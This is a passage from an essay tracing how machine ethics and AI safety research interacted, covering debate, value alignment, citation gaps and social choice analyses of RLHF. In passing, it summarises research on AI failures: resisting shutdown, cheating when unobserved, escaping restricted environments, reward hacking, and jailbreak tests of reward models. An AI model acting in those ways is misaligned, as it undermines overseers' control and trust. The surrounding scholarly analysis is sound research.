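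He also described how the two groups might divide the work. As an illustration, he said that if a machine's utility function had 100,000 inputs, AI researchers might think of 50,000 or 60,000 by themselves, and people who had thought harder about applied ethics could supply others. This gives the ethicist a modest job, because the computer scientist has already decided that the machine will maximise a utility function and the ethicist only adds missing inputs.

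At the first workshop, Marchant and Wallach presented a pilot project on the international governance of AI, and nearly everyone present agreed to work on it. This was the workshop's clearest result, though it had little to do with either field's technical work. The project's later partners included the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Its report called for an international congress on AI governance by November 2019. On value alignment and machine ethics, the report advised funders to support as many approaches as possible, which suggests that the participants had not agreed on which were promising. Participants in the first workshop gave little or no attention to algorithmic bias and transparency, which soon became central subjects in AI ethics.

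Wallach and colleagues say the project's major output was the workshops' part in creating an AI safety community, but they admit that nobody can measure it. They point to participants who later became more prominent, which is weak evidence because Russell and Selman were well known before the first workshop. The group did at least stay in touch. In December 2018, Rossi, Russell, Selman and Wallach discussed the findings together at a public panel, Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

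### Advisory boards and the Asilomar principles

The announcements and biographies that mention Rossi's and Russell's posts at the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centres give names and titles but do not describe any advice. The titles show that the organizations wanted the connection, but not how often the boards met, whether anyone asked Rossi about machine ethics, or what she answered. Private advice could still have mattered, so the lack of detail is not evidence that the boards were inactive. Rossi and Russell's work with ethicists on Wallach's project is better documented, since both contributed to its report.

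An adviser seems more likely to have influenced the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of the institute's January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Wallach gave a talk there. His slides, *Silo-Busting* (2017), listed fields that could help make AI beneficial, from machine ethics to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They also listed tensions between the groups, such as misunderstandings over terms, near-term problems versus existential risks, and "naysaying" versus ways forward. Safety researchers at the conference could therefore hear the case for machine ethics from someone in the field.

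One of the principles, on value alignment, is that designers should make sure the goals and behaviours of highly autonomous systems "align with human values throughout their operation" (quoted in Gabriel 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*). A machine ethicist or almost any safety researcher of the time could have written this. The principle does not specify whose values it means or how to choose among them, which are questions an ethicist might have pressed. But a group that wants many signatures has reason to keep its wording vague, so the wording alone does not show whether ethicists influenced it.

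### Irving and Askell on human judges

Geoffrey Irving, a machine learning researcher, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, both worked at OpenAI when they wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which argues for bringing other disciplines into safety research. The paper starts from one plan for teaching a machine human values. Researchers ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, train a model to predict the answers, and then train the AI system to score well according to that model.

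Even if the machine learning works perfectly, the plan fails if people give bad answers. People favour their own group, lack specialist knowledge and cannot think through very long problems. The right answer may also depend on where they live. In the trust game that Conitzer's group analysed, only some communities may expect player 2 to return at least half the money. Irving and Askell want machines to learn the answers people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and help noticing their biases. They call this reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy, and warn that the concept may not work for real people.

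They focus on a method called debate, which Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. For example, if someone asks where to go on holiday, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The person may not have thought of these points but can still judge the argument.

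Irving and Askell hoped that the most convincing argument would be a true one, but this depends on the judge. A judge who corrects a bias when it comes to light would reward honest debaters, while one who likes to hear the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it, and training would make them better at it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with judges below it, but they did not know which side most people fall on.

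AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge. The experiments were meant to test whether the honest debater wins when both sides argue as well as they can. Social scientists could run them without knowing any machine learning.

They had already tried two versions of the debate informally. In one, both debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and one of them lies about it. The debaters draw rectangles to point things out, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas, until one pixel was enough to settle the dispute. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie quickly. An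 AI system might not find this hard, so the honest debater could win when people play but lose when AI systems do.

In the other version, experts debated theoretical computer science in front of laypeople. In the first debate, the judge picked the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. In the second, on how fast quantum computers could solve a type of logic problem, the researchers let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. Two informal debates prove very little, and Irving and Askell offer the second only as an example.

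Larger experiments could test particular biases. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent around 5,000 CVs in response to real job advertisements, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell ask whether debate would reduce such discrimination, since judges might see an argument against a candidate based on their name as obviously racist.

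They also want to know whether some people are reliably better judges, whether good judgment in one subject carries over to others, and whether training or teamwork helps. They draw on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that some amateurs forecast world events better than many professionals, and that brief training improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Researchers might find or train "superjudges" in the same way. Teamwork does not always help, because a majority vote can make weak judgment worse.

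"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (Irving and Askell, 2019) asks specifically for people from psychology, economics, political science and similar fields who can design careful experiments, because aligning a very capable system might take millions of short judgments from tens of thousands of people. The paper leaves aside what is objectively good, since nobody can yet train a machine on that, and mostly discusses the values of one person at a time.

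### Gabriel on fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, concentrated on the values of many people who disagree, a subject Irving and Askell had mostly left aside. Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, getting a machine to follow some set of values, and a normative part, choosing the values. He argues against what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can solve the technical part first and later load in whatever values people like.

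Gabriel doubts this mainly because the way engineers build a machine may limit which moralities it can follow. Reinforcement learning suits utilitarianism, since both involve maximising a total. It suits rights less well, because a right forbids certain acts even when they would do more good overall. Engineers can add constraints, but Gabriel notes that the most promising method requires someone to specify them fully in advance, and that the system then respects them only approximately. Kantian ethics is harder still, because the machine would have to understand what a reason is. Wallach's illustration assumed a utility function that ethicists would help complete. If Gabriel is right, ethicists should have a say before anyone decides to give the machine a utility function.

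He presents this only as a possibility. His argument doesn't rule out that a system that maximises reward might learn to respect rights if people consistently rewarded it for doing so.

Letting the machine learn from examples does not avoid the choice of values either, because someone has to decide whose behaviour it learns from and whether to exclude people who behave badly. People may also be mistaken, so Gabriel, citing the Moral Machine experiment, concludes that data from them cannot solve the problem by itself.

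He then separates six goals that discussions of alignment often run together.

| A system could align with a person's | So it does | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may take them too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend harm or be misinformed, and nobody can continuously direct a very fast system |
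| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People choose things that harm them, and those with few opportunities learn to want little |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt others |
| Interests | What is best for the person | Something can benefit one person and wrong another, as theft does |
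| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values |

Irving and Askell define alignment in terms close to informed preferences, so Gabriel's objection applies to their definition. They could answer that prejudice is one of the limitations they want to remove. But to remove it, someone has to make a moral judgment about which preferences are prejudices, and experiments can't settle that.

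Gabriel prefers values because moral principles can combine the other goals. For example, a machine could follow its user's intentions unless that would harm someone else. In choosing the principles, Gabriel accepts that people disagree about morality, which Yampolskiy had used as an argument against machine ethics. He argues that even if philosophers found the true moral theory, they could not persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone, and building it into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. He instead looks for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, an idea he takes from political philosophers, especially John Rawls.

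One way to find them is to look for what people already agree on for different reasons. Human rights are his best example. Most people accept rights against violence, but these only specify what a machine should avoid. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance but have less support. Published codes of AI ethics appear to share words such as "fairness", but the words may mean different things in different codes. In a survey of 84 such documents, the largest share came from companies, and few came from Africa or South America.

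Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and to leave room for human control. They might also want it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

He also considers social choice. He doubts that a machine could keep adding up everyone's preferences, because those preferences are inconsistent and because work following the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that every rule for combining them breaks some reasonable-looking condition. He is more hopeful about letting people discuss and vote on the principles themselves, since this would give the result legitimacy. But they would first need to agree on how to vote, which he recognizes could lead to a regress.

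These approaches assume that people are free and equal, so someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to call the outcome fair. Choosing principles because they are fair rather than true is therefore less neutral than it sounds. Widely accepted principles can also be wrong, and Gabriel, like Conitzer, worries about tying machines too closely to present-day morality.

### Access, independence and traceable effect

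Ethicists employed by AI companies had the easiest access to the people building AI. Gabriel thanks 21 colleagues at DeepMind, including co-founder Shane Legg and several safety researchers. Wallach had to raise money to bring researchers together for two-day meetings.

However, he was freer to criticise them. The Future of Life Institute paid for his workshops, but the project's report faults the institute's Puerto Rico meeting for leaving out whole fields. An employee who finds a fault may have to report it to the company responsible. Irving and Askell write that a negative result about debate would be valuable because it would leave time to try other methods or to slow down dangerous development. But OpenAI would have an interest in the result, and Irving had helped invent the method. Their announcement of the paper for OpenAI describes regular meetings with outside social scientists,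 which could provide some check. Gabriel ends his paper by saying that technologists must choose what to build and why, but he does not apply this to DeepMind specifically.

The employees' papers had the clearest influence, partly because papers are easier to trace than conversations. According to the same announcement, OpenAI was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) cites Irving and Askell, and its title suggests a hopeful answer to their question about judges. It also cites two studies in which one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. The question was still open when *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) took it up, again citing their paper.

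Gabriel followed his paper with *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a chapter with Vafa Ghazavi that treats unfair algorithms and the control of advanced AI as parts of the same problem. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws on the 2020 paper for its view that an AI system's principles should come from a fair process and have people's active support. Gabriel was also its lead author, so it is poor evidence that others adopted his idea. Citations also don't show that either company trained a system differently because of the advice.

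Neither staff paper had an obvious role for a machine ethicist, since Irving and Askell wanted experimenters and Gabriel relied mainly on political philosophy. But Gabriel had read work in machine ethics, the older field. He cites the book *Moral Machines*, a paper by Allen, Wallach and Smit on top-down and bottom-up design, and Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which checks a machine's outputs against moral constraints. He also cites Jessica Taylor's quantilizers from the Phoenix workshop and a paper by Matthias Scheutz's group from AAAI's 2017 workshops. Safety researchers at DeepMind could therefore encounter machine ethics in the work of a colleague outside the field.

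## What each field did not take up

Researchers normally cite the work they use from another field. If safety researchers and machine ethicists ignored each other, or ignored the people who worked in both fields, the reference lists of their main publications should show it.

### Four reference lists

Three influential papers offer a reasonable test of what AI safety did not take up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gave the mathematics of the approach that Ryan Carey later criticised at AIES. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, nearly all of them at DeepMind, proposed training one model to predict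 what a user wants and then using its predictions to train an agent.

For machine ethics, the obvious source is *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines described in 49 papers. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), it is the field's only systematic review. The table lists each cited work under the field in which its authors mostly worked.

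| Text | References | Works from the other field | Works by Wallach, Rossi or Conitzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | 0 | 0 |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | About 185 | 0 | 0 |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues, 2020 | 155 | 4 | 5, all by Wallach |

The safety texts do not cite *Moral Machines*, Michael and Susan Anderson or James Moor. Two of them cite a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni on how to formalise Asimov's first law, which is the closest they come to citing machine ethics. Weld counts as a broker on the loose definition, so safety researchers did cite one broker, though for work he had done two decades earlier.

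*Concrete Problems* has a section on related efforts that leaves out machine ethics, which makes the omission more informative than the bare count. Amodei and colleagues cover engineers who verify aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and a "futurist community" that includes the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. They also list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, with 23 references across these topics. Six of the references are on fairness, a central subject of AI ethics.

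The zeros for the brokers' own papers are less informative. Both 2016 texts appeared in June, after Rossi's group had published its position paper but before most of the social choice work existed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also has a short reference list, mainly of works in robotics, machine learning and economics. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is almost the only AI safety work listed, so the absence of another field is poor evidence that the researchers neglected it.

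The 2018 text is a better test because in it Leike and colleagues ask how a system should combine different users' preferences and trade them off against each other, the question that Rossi's and Conitzer's groups had been working on. Leike and colleagues cite two other papers on social choice and AI, by Seth Baum and Mahendra Prasad, but none of the brokers' papers on the subject. Greene and Rossi's position paper, the Duke group's frameworks and the system built from the Moral Machine data were all public by then.

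Leike and colleagues cite three papers by at least one of David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman, all on training agents with human help, but not their paper on ethical decisions from the Phoenix workshop. Abel wrote one of the cited papers with several co-authors, including Owain Evans. Amodei and colleagues list Evans's work on learning preferences under the Future of Humanity Institute. So some people who had worked in the two fields wrote together, but on a technical subject.

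### Safety work in the machine ethics survey

Tolmeijer and colleagues cite four safety works: *Superintelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* from 2001, Gabriel's paper on values, and a paper that Stuart Armstrong gave at the Austin workshop. Baum's paper on social choice and Miles Brundage's on the limitations and risks of machine ethics could arguably be counted too. Even with those two, safety works make up less than 4 percent of the survey's references. The survey cites nothing from the lines of research that Amodei, Hadfield-Menell and Leike began.

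Tolmeijer and colleagues count Armstrong's paper among the 48 ethical machines in their survey. Amodei and colleagues also cite it, as do Leike and colleagues. Under the survey's classification, then, each of these two safety texts cites one work of machine ethics, written by a safety researcher. The survey also includes Abel's paper and the Liverpool group's proof from Austin, so at least three of its 48 machines came from the AAAI workshops.

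Part of the gap comes from the survey's search terms. A paper had to contain the word "implementation" and one of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics", "artificial morality" or "robot ethics". "Value alignment" was not among them. Tolmeijer and colleagues considered "Friendly AI", an early name for part of AI safety, but excluded it because they took it to describe theoretical approaches to machine ethics. Their footnote cites Yudkowsky's paper but credits the term to "Yampolsky", confusing Yudkowsky with Yampolskiy, who rejected machine ethics.

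The same search may explain why Rossi and Conitzer are missing from the survey, although both had published on its subject. The search returned 706 results from eight databases, including duplicates, and only four came from AAAI's publications. A second round followed up the related work of the papers already found. The survey also left out general proposals without implementation details, which would exclude the position papers from both groups. It does include the voting system by Noothigattu and colleagues, so it covers the brokers' idea indirectly.

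Machine ethicists still cited Wallach, but all five citations are to work published by 2010, and none is to his later attempts to bring the fields together. Of the three researchers who most clearly count as brokers, one was well known in his original field and the other two appear in none of the four lists.

Four texts are too few to show what two fields did. A different choice of safety papers could raise a count of zero to two or three, and reference lists record only what people chose to acknowledge. Russell co-chaired the first of Wallach's workshops with him in April 2016, two months before his own paper came out, and must have heard a good deal about machine ethics there. Leike and colleagues thank Gabriel for detailed feedback. The Future of Life Institute helped fund both 2016 safety texts, as it had the work of Rossi, Conitzer and Wallach. These safety researchers had contact with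 the brokers or shared a funder with them, but this did not lead to citations.

### Two objections from machine ethicists

Machine ethicists also criticised safety research directly. In 2017 Thomas Arnold, Daniel Kasenberg and Matthias Scheutz objected to the idea that a machine could learn values from people's behaviour alone, because behaviour does not show which choices follow a rule. For example, a robot in a hospital might notice that visitors never open a certain door. The visitors may have no reason to go in, or they may know that they are not allowed to. Their behaviour is the same either way, but it would be wrong for the robot to go in only in the second case.

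In 2020 Gabriel cited a 2017 workshop paper from Scheutz's group, but neither Leike and colleagues in 2018 nor Tolmeijer and colleagues mentioned the objection. The safety researchers had something like an answer to it. In Russell's approach, the person knows that the robot is learning and can act in ways that teach it. Leike and colleagues go further and let the user give scores, compare two behaviours or correct an action. A user could give the robot a low score for opening the door even if no visitor ever went near the door.

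That deals with the door, if the user thinks of it. It does not give the robot the rule, which might also cover a locked cupboard that no one has asked about. The robot would have to generalise from the door to the cupboard, and neither field had settled whether a machine learning system would do so correctly.

Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor made a broader objection in 2020, contrasting value alignment with embodied virtue. Virtue ethics focuses on moral character and competence, unlike theories that focus on consequences or rules. A machine could match people's stated values in familiar cases and still lack the skill to notice what is morally important in a new one.

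The three safety texts appeared before Wallach and Vallor raised their objection, so they could not answer it. The objection is also harder to turn into an experiment than the hospital door case, since a researcher would first need a way to measure virtue in a machine. Vishwanath and Slavkovik mention later work that used neural networks and reinforcement learning to build "virtuous" agents, but they describe it as small experiments that still need testing on large real-world problems.

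### The case that the values could wait

Safety researchers could reasonably reply that they left machine ethics out because it concerned a different problem. In 2018 Paul Christiano defined alignment as getting a system to try to do what its operator wants, a goal now usually called intent alignment. On this definition, alignment comes before the question of which values are right, because the correct moral theory is of no use until researchers can get a machine to reliably pursue a goal they choose.

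Leike and colleagues adopt a similar definition and explicitly exclude what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should serve, how to combine those of several people, and when the agent should disobey. They call these questions obviously important but outside the scope of a technical paper about one agent and one user. They claim that their method works with any ethical theory, preferences or legal framework, as long as people can supply enough feedback.

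The method assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, as most humans can, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. If both assumptions hold, people could train agents to do things they could not do themselves.

Most of the failures that worried Leike and colleagues would be failures under any moral theory. An agent might stop people from switching it off, do irreversible damage on the way to its goal, cheat when nobody is watching, escape from a restricted environment or create other agents that nobody controls. A Kantian and a utilitarian would both want a cleaning robot that does none of these things, so researchers can work on the failures without first settling which moral theory is right.

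*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the mathematics completely separates the two questions. A woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 50 of each kind or 90 of one kind.

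Suppose that θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she likes staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she has almost no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that a person teaching a robot should sometimes choose an action that is not the best in itself.

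The calculation would be the same if the two products were poisons. The robot aims only to satisfy the woman's preferences, so her morals can affect its choices only through θ, the parameter that represents those preferences. A machine ethicist may find this alarming, but for the safety researcher it is an advantage, because the result holds whatever people turn out to value.

Machine ethics also had few tools for someone who worked this way. Of the 48 machines in the 2020 survey, only two used reinforcement learning, which both of these safety proposals used. Logical reasoning was the most common method, and about a tenth of the papers relied on learning alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, and that few included code. They also found that the field had no benchmarks and no agreement on what a correct output would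 be.

Amodei and colleagues applied the same standard to other related research. They praised the work on aircraft systems but noted that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning. They described MIRI's research, which is plainly about AI safety, as more philosophical and not much focused on applications to modern systems. If they considered machine ethics at all, they probably judged it by its methods too. But they still mentioned MIRI and cited several of its papers, so a difference in methods does not fully explain why they left out machine ethics.

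Machine ethicists made a similar judgment about safety research. Tolmeijer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that artificial general intelligence did not yet exist and that machines built for a single domain therefore seemed suitable. Brundage had warned that a machine might lack the knowledge or computing power for the situation it faced, and they replied that a narrow domain reduces some of those risks. This is one of the few direct answers to a critic in any of the four texts, and it sets aside the highly capable systems that most worried safety researchers.

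### Where the two questions meet

The machine ethicists' best reply is that the two questions are harder to separate than the office-supplies example suggests. The "preference payload" includes when an agent should disobey, and a system that acts on its user's intentions already settles this by obeying. If the user wants to hurt a neighbour, a method that concerns one agent and one user takes the neighbour into account only through the user's feedback. Leaving the question out of a research paper is harmless, but a company that sells the system has to answer it.

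Gabriel's argument about the limits of reinforcement learning also casts doubt on the claim that the method suits any ethical theory. But Leike and colleagues give a short proof that if the agent behaves well in at least one possible history, then there is a reward function under which the best policy behaves well. Because this function scores whole histories, it could in principle express rights by giving a low score to every history in which the agent violates someone's right, however much good the violation did.

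But the proof shows only that a suitable reward function exists, not that a machine could learn it from a realistic amount of feedback. Some moralities may need far more feedback than others, and Leike and colleagues concede in a parenthesis that the choice of values might affect how much is necessary. If the difference were large, an engineer would want to know which values the machine was meant to learn before choosing the method, so the ethicists' question could not be postponed.

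Vishwanath and Slavkovik gave a late version of the reply in 2025, when alignment researchers were relying heavily on human feedback. They call alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak" and argue that "human consensus alone is not sufficient". Besides the familiar problem of whom to consult, they point out that people's values change after training ends and that international politics can upset an agreement within months. They suggest adding norms in logical form, or letting agents work out some ethics from their environment. They also admit that machine ethics has not done better, and that neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour from machines.

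In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) turn the distinction that Wallach and his co-authors drew between top-down and bottom-up design into a continuum, and place safety methods on it. Learning from human feedback and inferring goals from behaviour are at the bottom-up end, where no moral principle is stated directly. The risks there include reward hacking and training data that an attacker has tampered with. Such training may also put only a "safety wrapper" around a model. Explicit rules, at the top-down end, are easier for a regulator to oversee but contradict one another and miss cases. The researchers recommend mixtures, such as reinforcement learning with a moral principle built into the rewards.

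This paper, which is framed as a contribution to AI safety, clearly uses earlier work by a researcher active in both fields, though it came nearly two decades after the scheme it uses. Tennant and colleagues also mention conditional preference networks as a way to compare a machine's preferences with a community's norms, which is close to what Rossi's group had done.

They also leave out the question of whose values to use as beyond the scope of their paper, much as Leike and colleagues had done, so people on both sides were willing to postpone it. They disagreed more about whether explicit moral principles would help with the technical part of the problem, for example by making a learning system harder to corrupt or easier to check. Researchers could have tested that in 2018 by training one agent with a stated principle in its rewards and another on feedback alone, and comparing how they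 failed. A result in favour of the principles would have given safety researchers a reason to read machine ethics even if they never wanted to discuss whose values were right.

### Coexistence and ignorance

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes four ways in which AI safety and AI ethics deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the differences, often calling for a focus on technical work. In compartmentalized coexistence, the groups share conferences and acknowledge each other politely but pursue separate agendas, so one may rediscover what the other already knows without citing it. In critical bridging, they discuss their disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

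They studied a different pair of fields, comparing the titles and abstracts of 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of AIES and of a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, both founded in 2018. The three AAAI workshops took place too early to be included. Every paper from the two conferences counts as AI ethics, including the machine ethics papers given at AIES and some safety papers. Titles and abstracts also cannot show who cited whom. The four categories may still fit machine ethics, but the data do not test this.

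Compartmentalized coexistence describes parts of 2015–2020 well, such as the separate ethics and safety sessions at Phoenix. The sentence in which Leike and colleagues set aside the preference payload is a courteous division of labour, but it also resembles the call to focus on technical work that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as disengagement. The right label depends on whether the writers meant to avoid the argument or to keep an already long paper from growing. There is little evidence of rediscovery, since the safety texts mostly did not address the brokers' questions.

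Other events do not fit this pattern. Yampolskiy confronted machine ethics in his chapter, at least in its subtitle. Wallach's workshops, the value alignment panel in San Francisco and Gabriel's paper were attempts to bridge the two fields. People often did more to connect the fields in meetings than in the papers they published afterwards.

None of the four categories describes *Concrete Problems* very well. Disengagement is deliberate, and coexistence requires at least a polite acknowledgement, but Amodei and colleagues neither mentioned machine ethics nor refused to discuss it. They may not have had it in mind at all, which is the problem Wallach described in his 2015 grant proposal. Workshops and introductions are a sensible remedy for that problem, but they would have done less for Leike and colleagues, who knew about the question of values and had decided to leave it to others.

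## Social choice in the training of language models

Leike and colleagues could set aside the question of whose preferences count because they were writing about one agent and one user. The companies that later built chatbots collected feedback from many people, who often disagreed. Their training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had to combine these people's preferences, a problem that Rossi's and Conitzer's groups had worked on. In late 2023, researchers began to analyse RLHF as a voting rule. If the brokers had a delayed influence on AI safety, it most likely came through this work.

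### From comparisons to a vote

In the first step of RLHF, people see two outputs that a language model produced for the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers then fit a reward model, a program that gives every output a score, to these choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses output A over output B depends only on the two scores, r(A) and r(B):

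P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being chosen, and an output that leads by 1 has a 73 percent probability. The fitting procedure finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Finally, the researchers train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

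The Duke group had used the same formula in its kidney exchange study, with each patient profile's weight in place of e^r. The formula comes from a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, so its use in both places is not evidence that either side borrowed from the other.

More comparisons make a reward model's scores more accurate if people agree apart from occasional slips, but no single set of scores describes everyone's preferences if they want different things. Suppose 51 people rank three outputs A, B, C and another 49 rank them B, C, A. A wins both of its head-to-head votes by 51 to 49, but a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons, with each pair appearing equally often, gives B the highest score. So does the Borda count, which here awards two points for a first place and one for a second.

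| Output | Borda points | Share of its comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 51% | 0 |
| B | 149 | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49 | 24.5% | −0.80 |

(Only the differences between scores matter, so the table sets A's at 0.)

The two rankings always agree under these conditions. When the model fits the data best, each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank outputs by how often they win, as the Borda count does. The model can still be wrong about particular pairs. Here it predicts that 67 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 49 percent do.

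Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the last step of training can turn a modest lead into near certainty. Their formula multiplies an output's likelihood by e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the original model produced A and B equally often, B would become about twice as likely as A at β = 1 and about 1,200 times as likely at β = 10.

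B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Borda count favours outputs most people find acceptable, and that critics accuse it of favouring bland ones. A more awkward problem is that B wins only because C is included. Nobody's first choice is C, but without it A would win by 51 to 49. Adding a paraphrase of A that everyone ranks just below the original also changes the result, with A beating B by 202 points to 198. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the winner can depend on which outputs the researchers sample.

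### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the Borda result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assumed unlimited data and a reward model that could give each output any score. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is choosing.

In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80 percent of the customers come from high-income families, most comparisons favour leaving the information out, and the chatbot learns to omit it. This saves most students a little reading but makes it much harder for the others to find out how they could afford college.

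Averaging how much each student would gain or lose could give the opposite answer, because a large benefit to a few would outweigh a small nuisance to many. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover those averages from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so they do not recommend always following the strongest feelings.

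They also show why the people giving feedback might lie. In the example with three outputs, the 51 people who favour A could claim to prefer C to B. The Borda count would then be 102 for A, 100 for C and 98 for B, so A would win. The lie needs some coordination. Workers paid to compare outputs may not care enough to try it, but an organised group with a political aim might.

In an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the hidden context was the instructions given to people who compared chatbot replies. They used a dataset published by Anthropic, in which some people had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on the whole set, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above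 a safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts, compared with 25.1 percent for the model trained on both halves. The model trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7 percent, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful of two ordinary replies.

To address this, the researchers built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output. A reply explaining how to cut down a stop sign gets a wide range, because it is helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The researchers then judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range. In the better of two versions, this lowered the jailbreak rate to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Most of the benefit came from using the low score, because when the researchers used the average of the range, the same model's jailbreak rate was 32.1 percent, worse than the standard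 model's. They tested only the reward models, not a chatbot trained with them.

### The case for choosing the rule openly

A workshop on social choice for AI ethics and safety, held in Berkeley in December 2023, led to a position paper by twelve people, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). They included Russell and Rachel Freedman, the first author of the kidney exchange study. They argued that developers already combine people's preferences in a way that is hard to see or flawed. They wanted developers to choose a method deliberately and to decide openly who gives feedback and in what form.

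Their simplest proposal changes one step of RLHF. A jury of several people ranks the outputs for each prompt, a voting rule combines their rankings into one, and the reward model is trained on the combined ranking. A second version trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an output. Developers could then simulate the ratings of a representative population and average them, even if the people who gave feedback were unrepresentative. The most radical version skips this kind of training and holds a simulated vote each time somebody uses the chatbot. It closely resembles the system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data, which also uses models of people to simulate their votes.

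The position paper also extends an idea from Rossi's group, which had considered treating ethics as one more agent with preferences. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could be the voters. People would say how well each output satisfies each principle, and the system would learn to rate outputs on each principle separately, then combine the ratings.

Even careful ways of combining people's judgments can produce contradictions. Suppose everyone agrees that a chatbot should give a reply only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks a reply is safe but unhelpful, a second thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both. A majority finds the reply safe and a majority finds it helpful, but a majority also thinks the chatbot should not give it. Conitzer and colleagues write that social choice researchers have studied such contradictions for decades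 and have methods for avoiding them, such as choosing the consistent set of conclusions closest to what people said.

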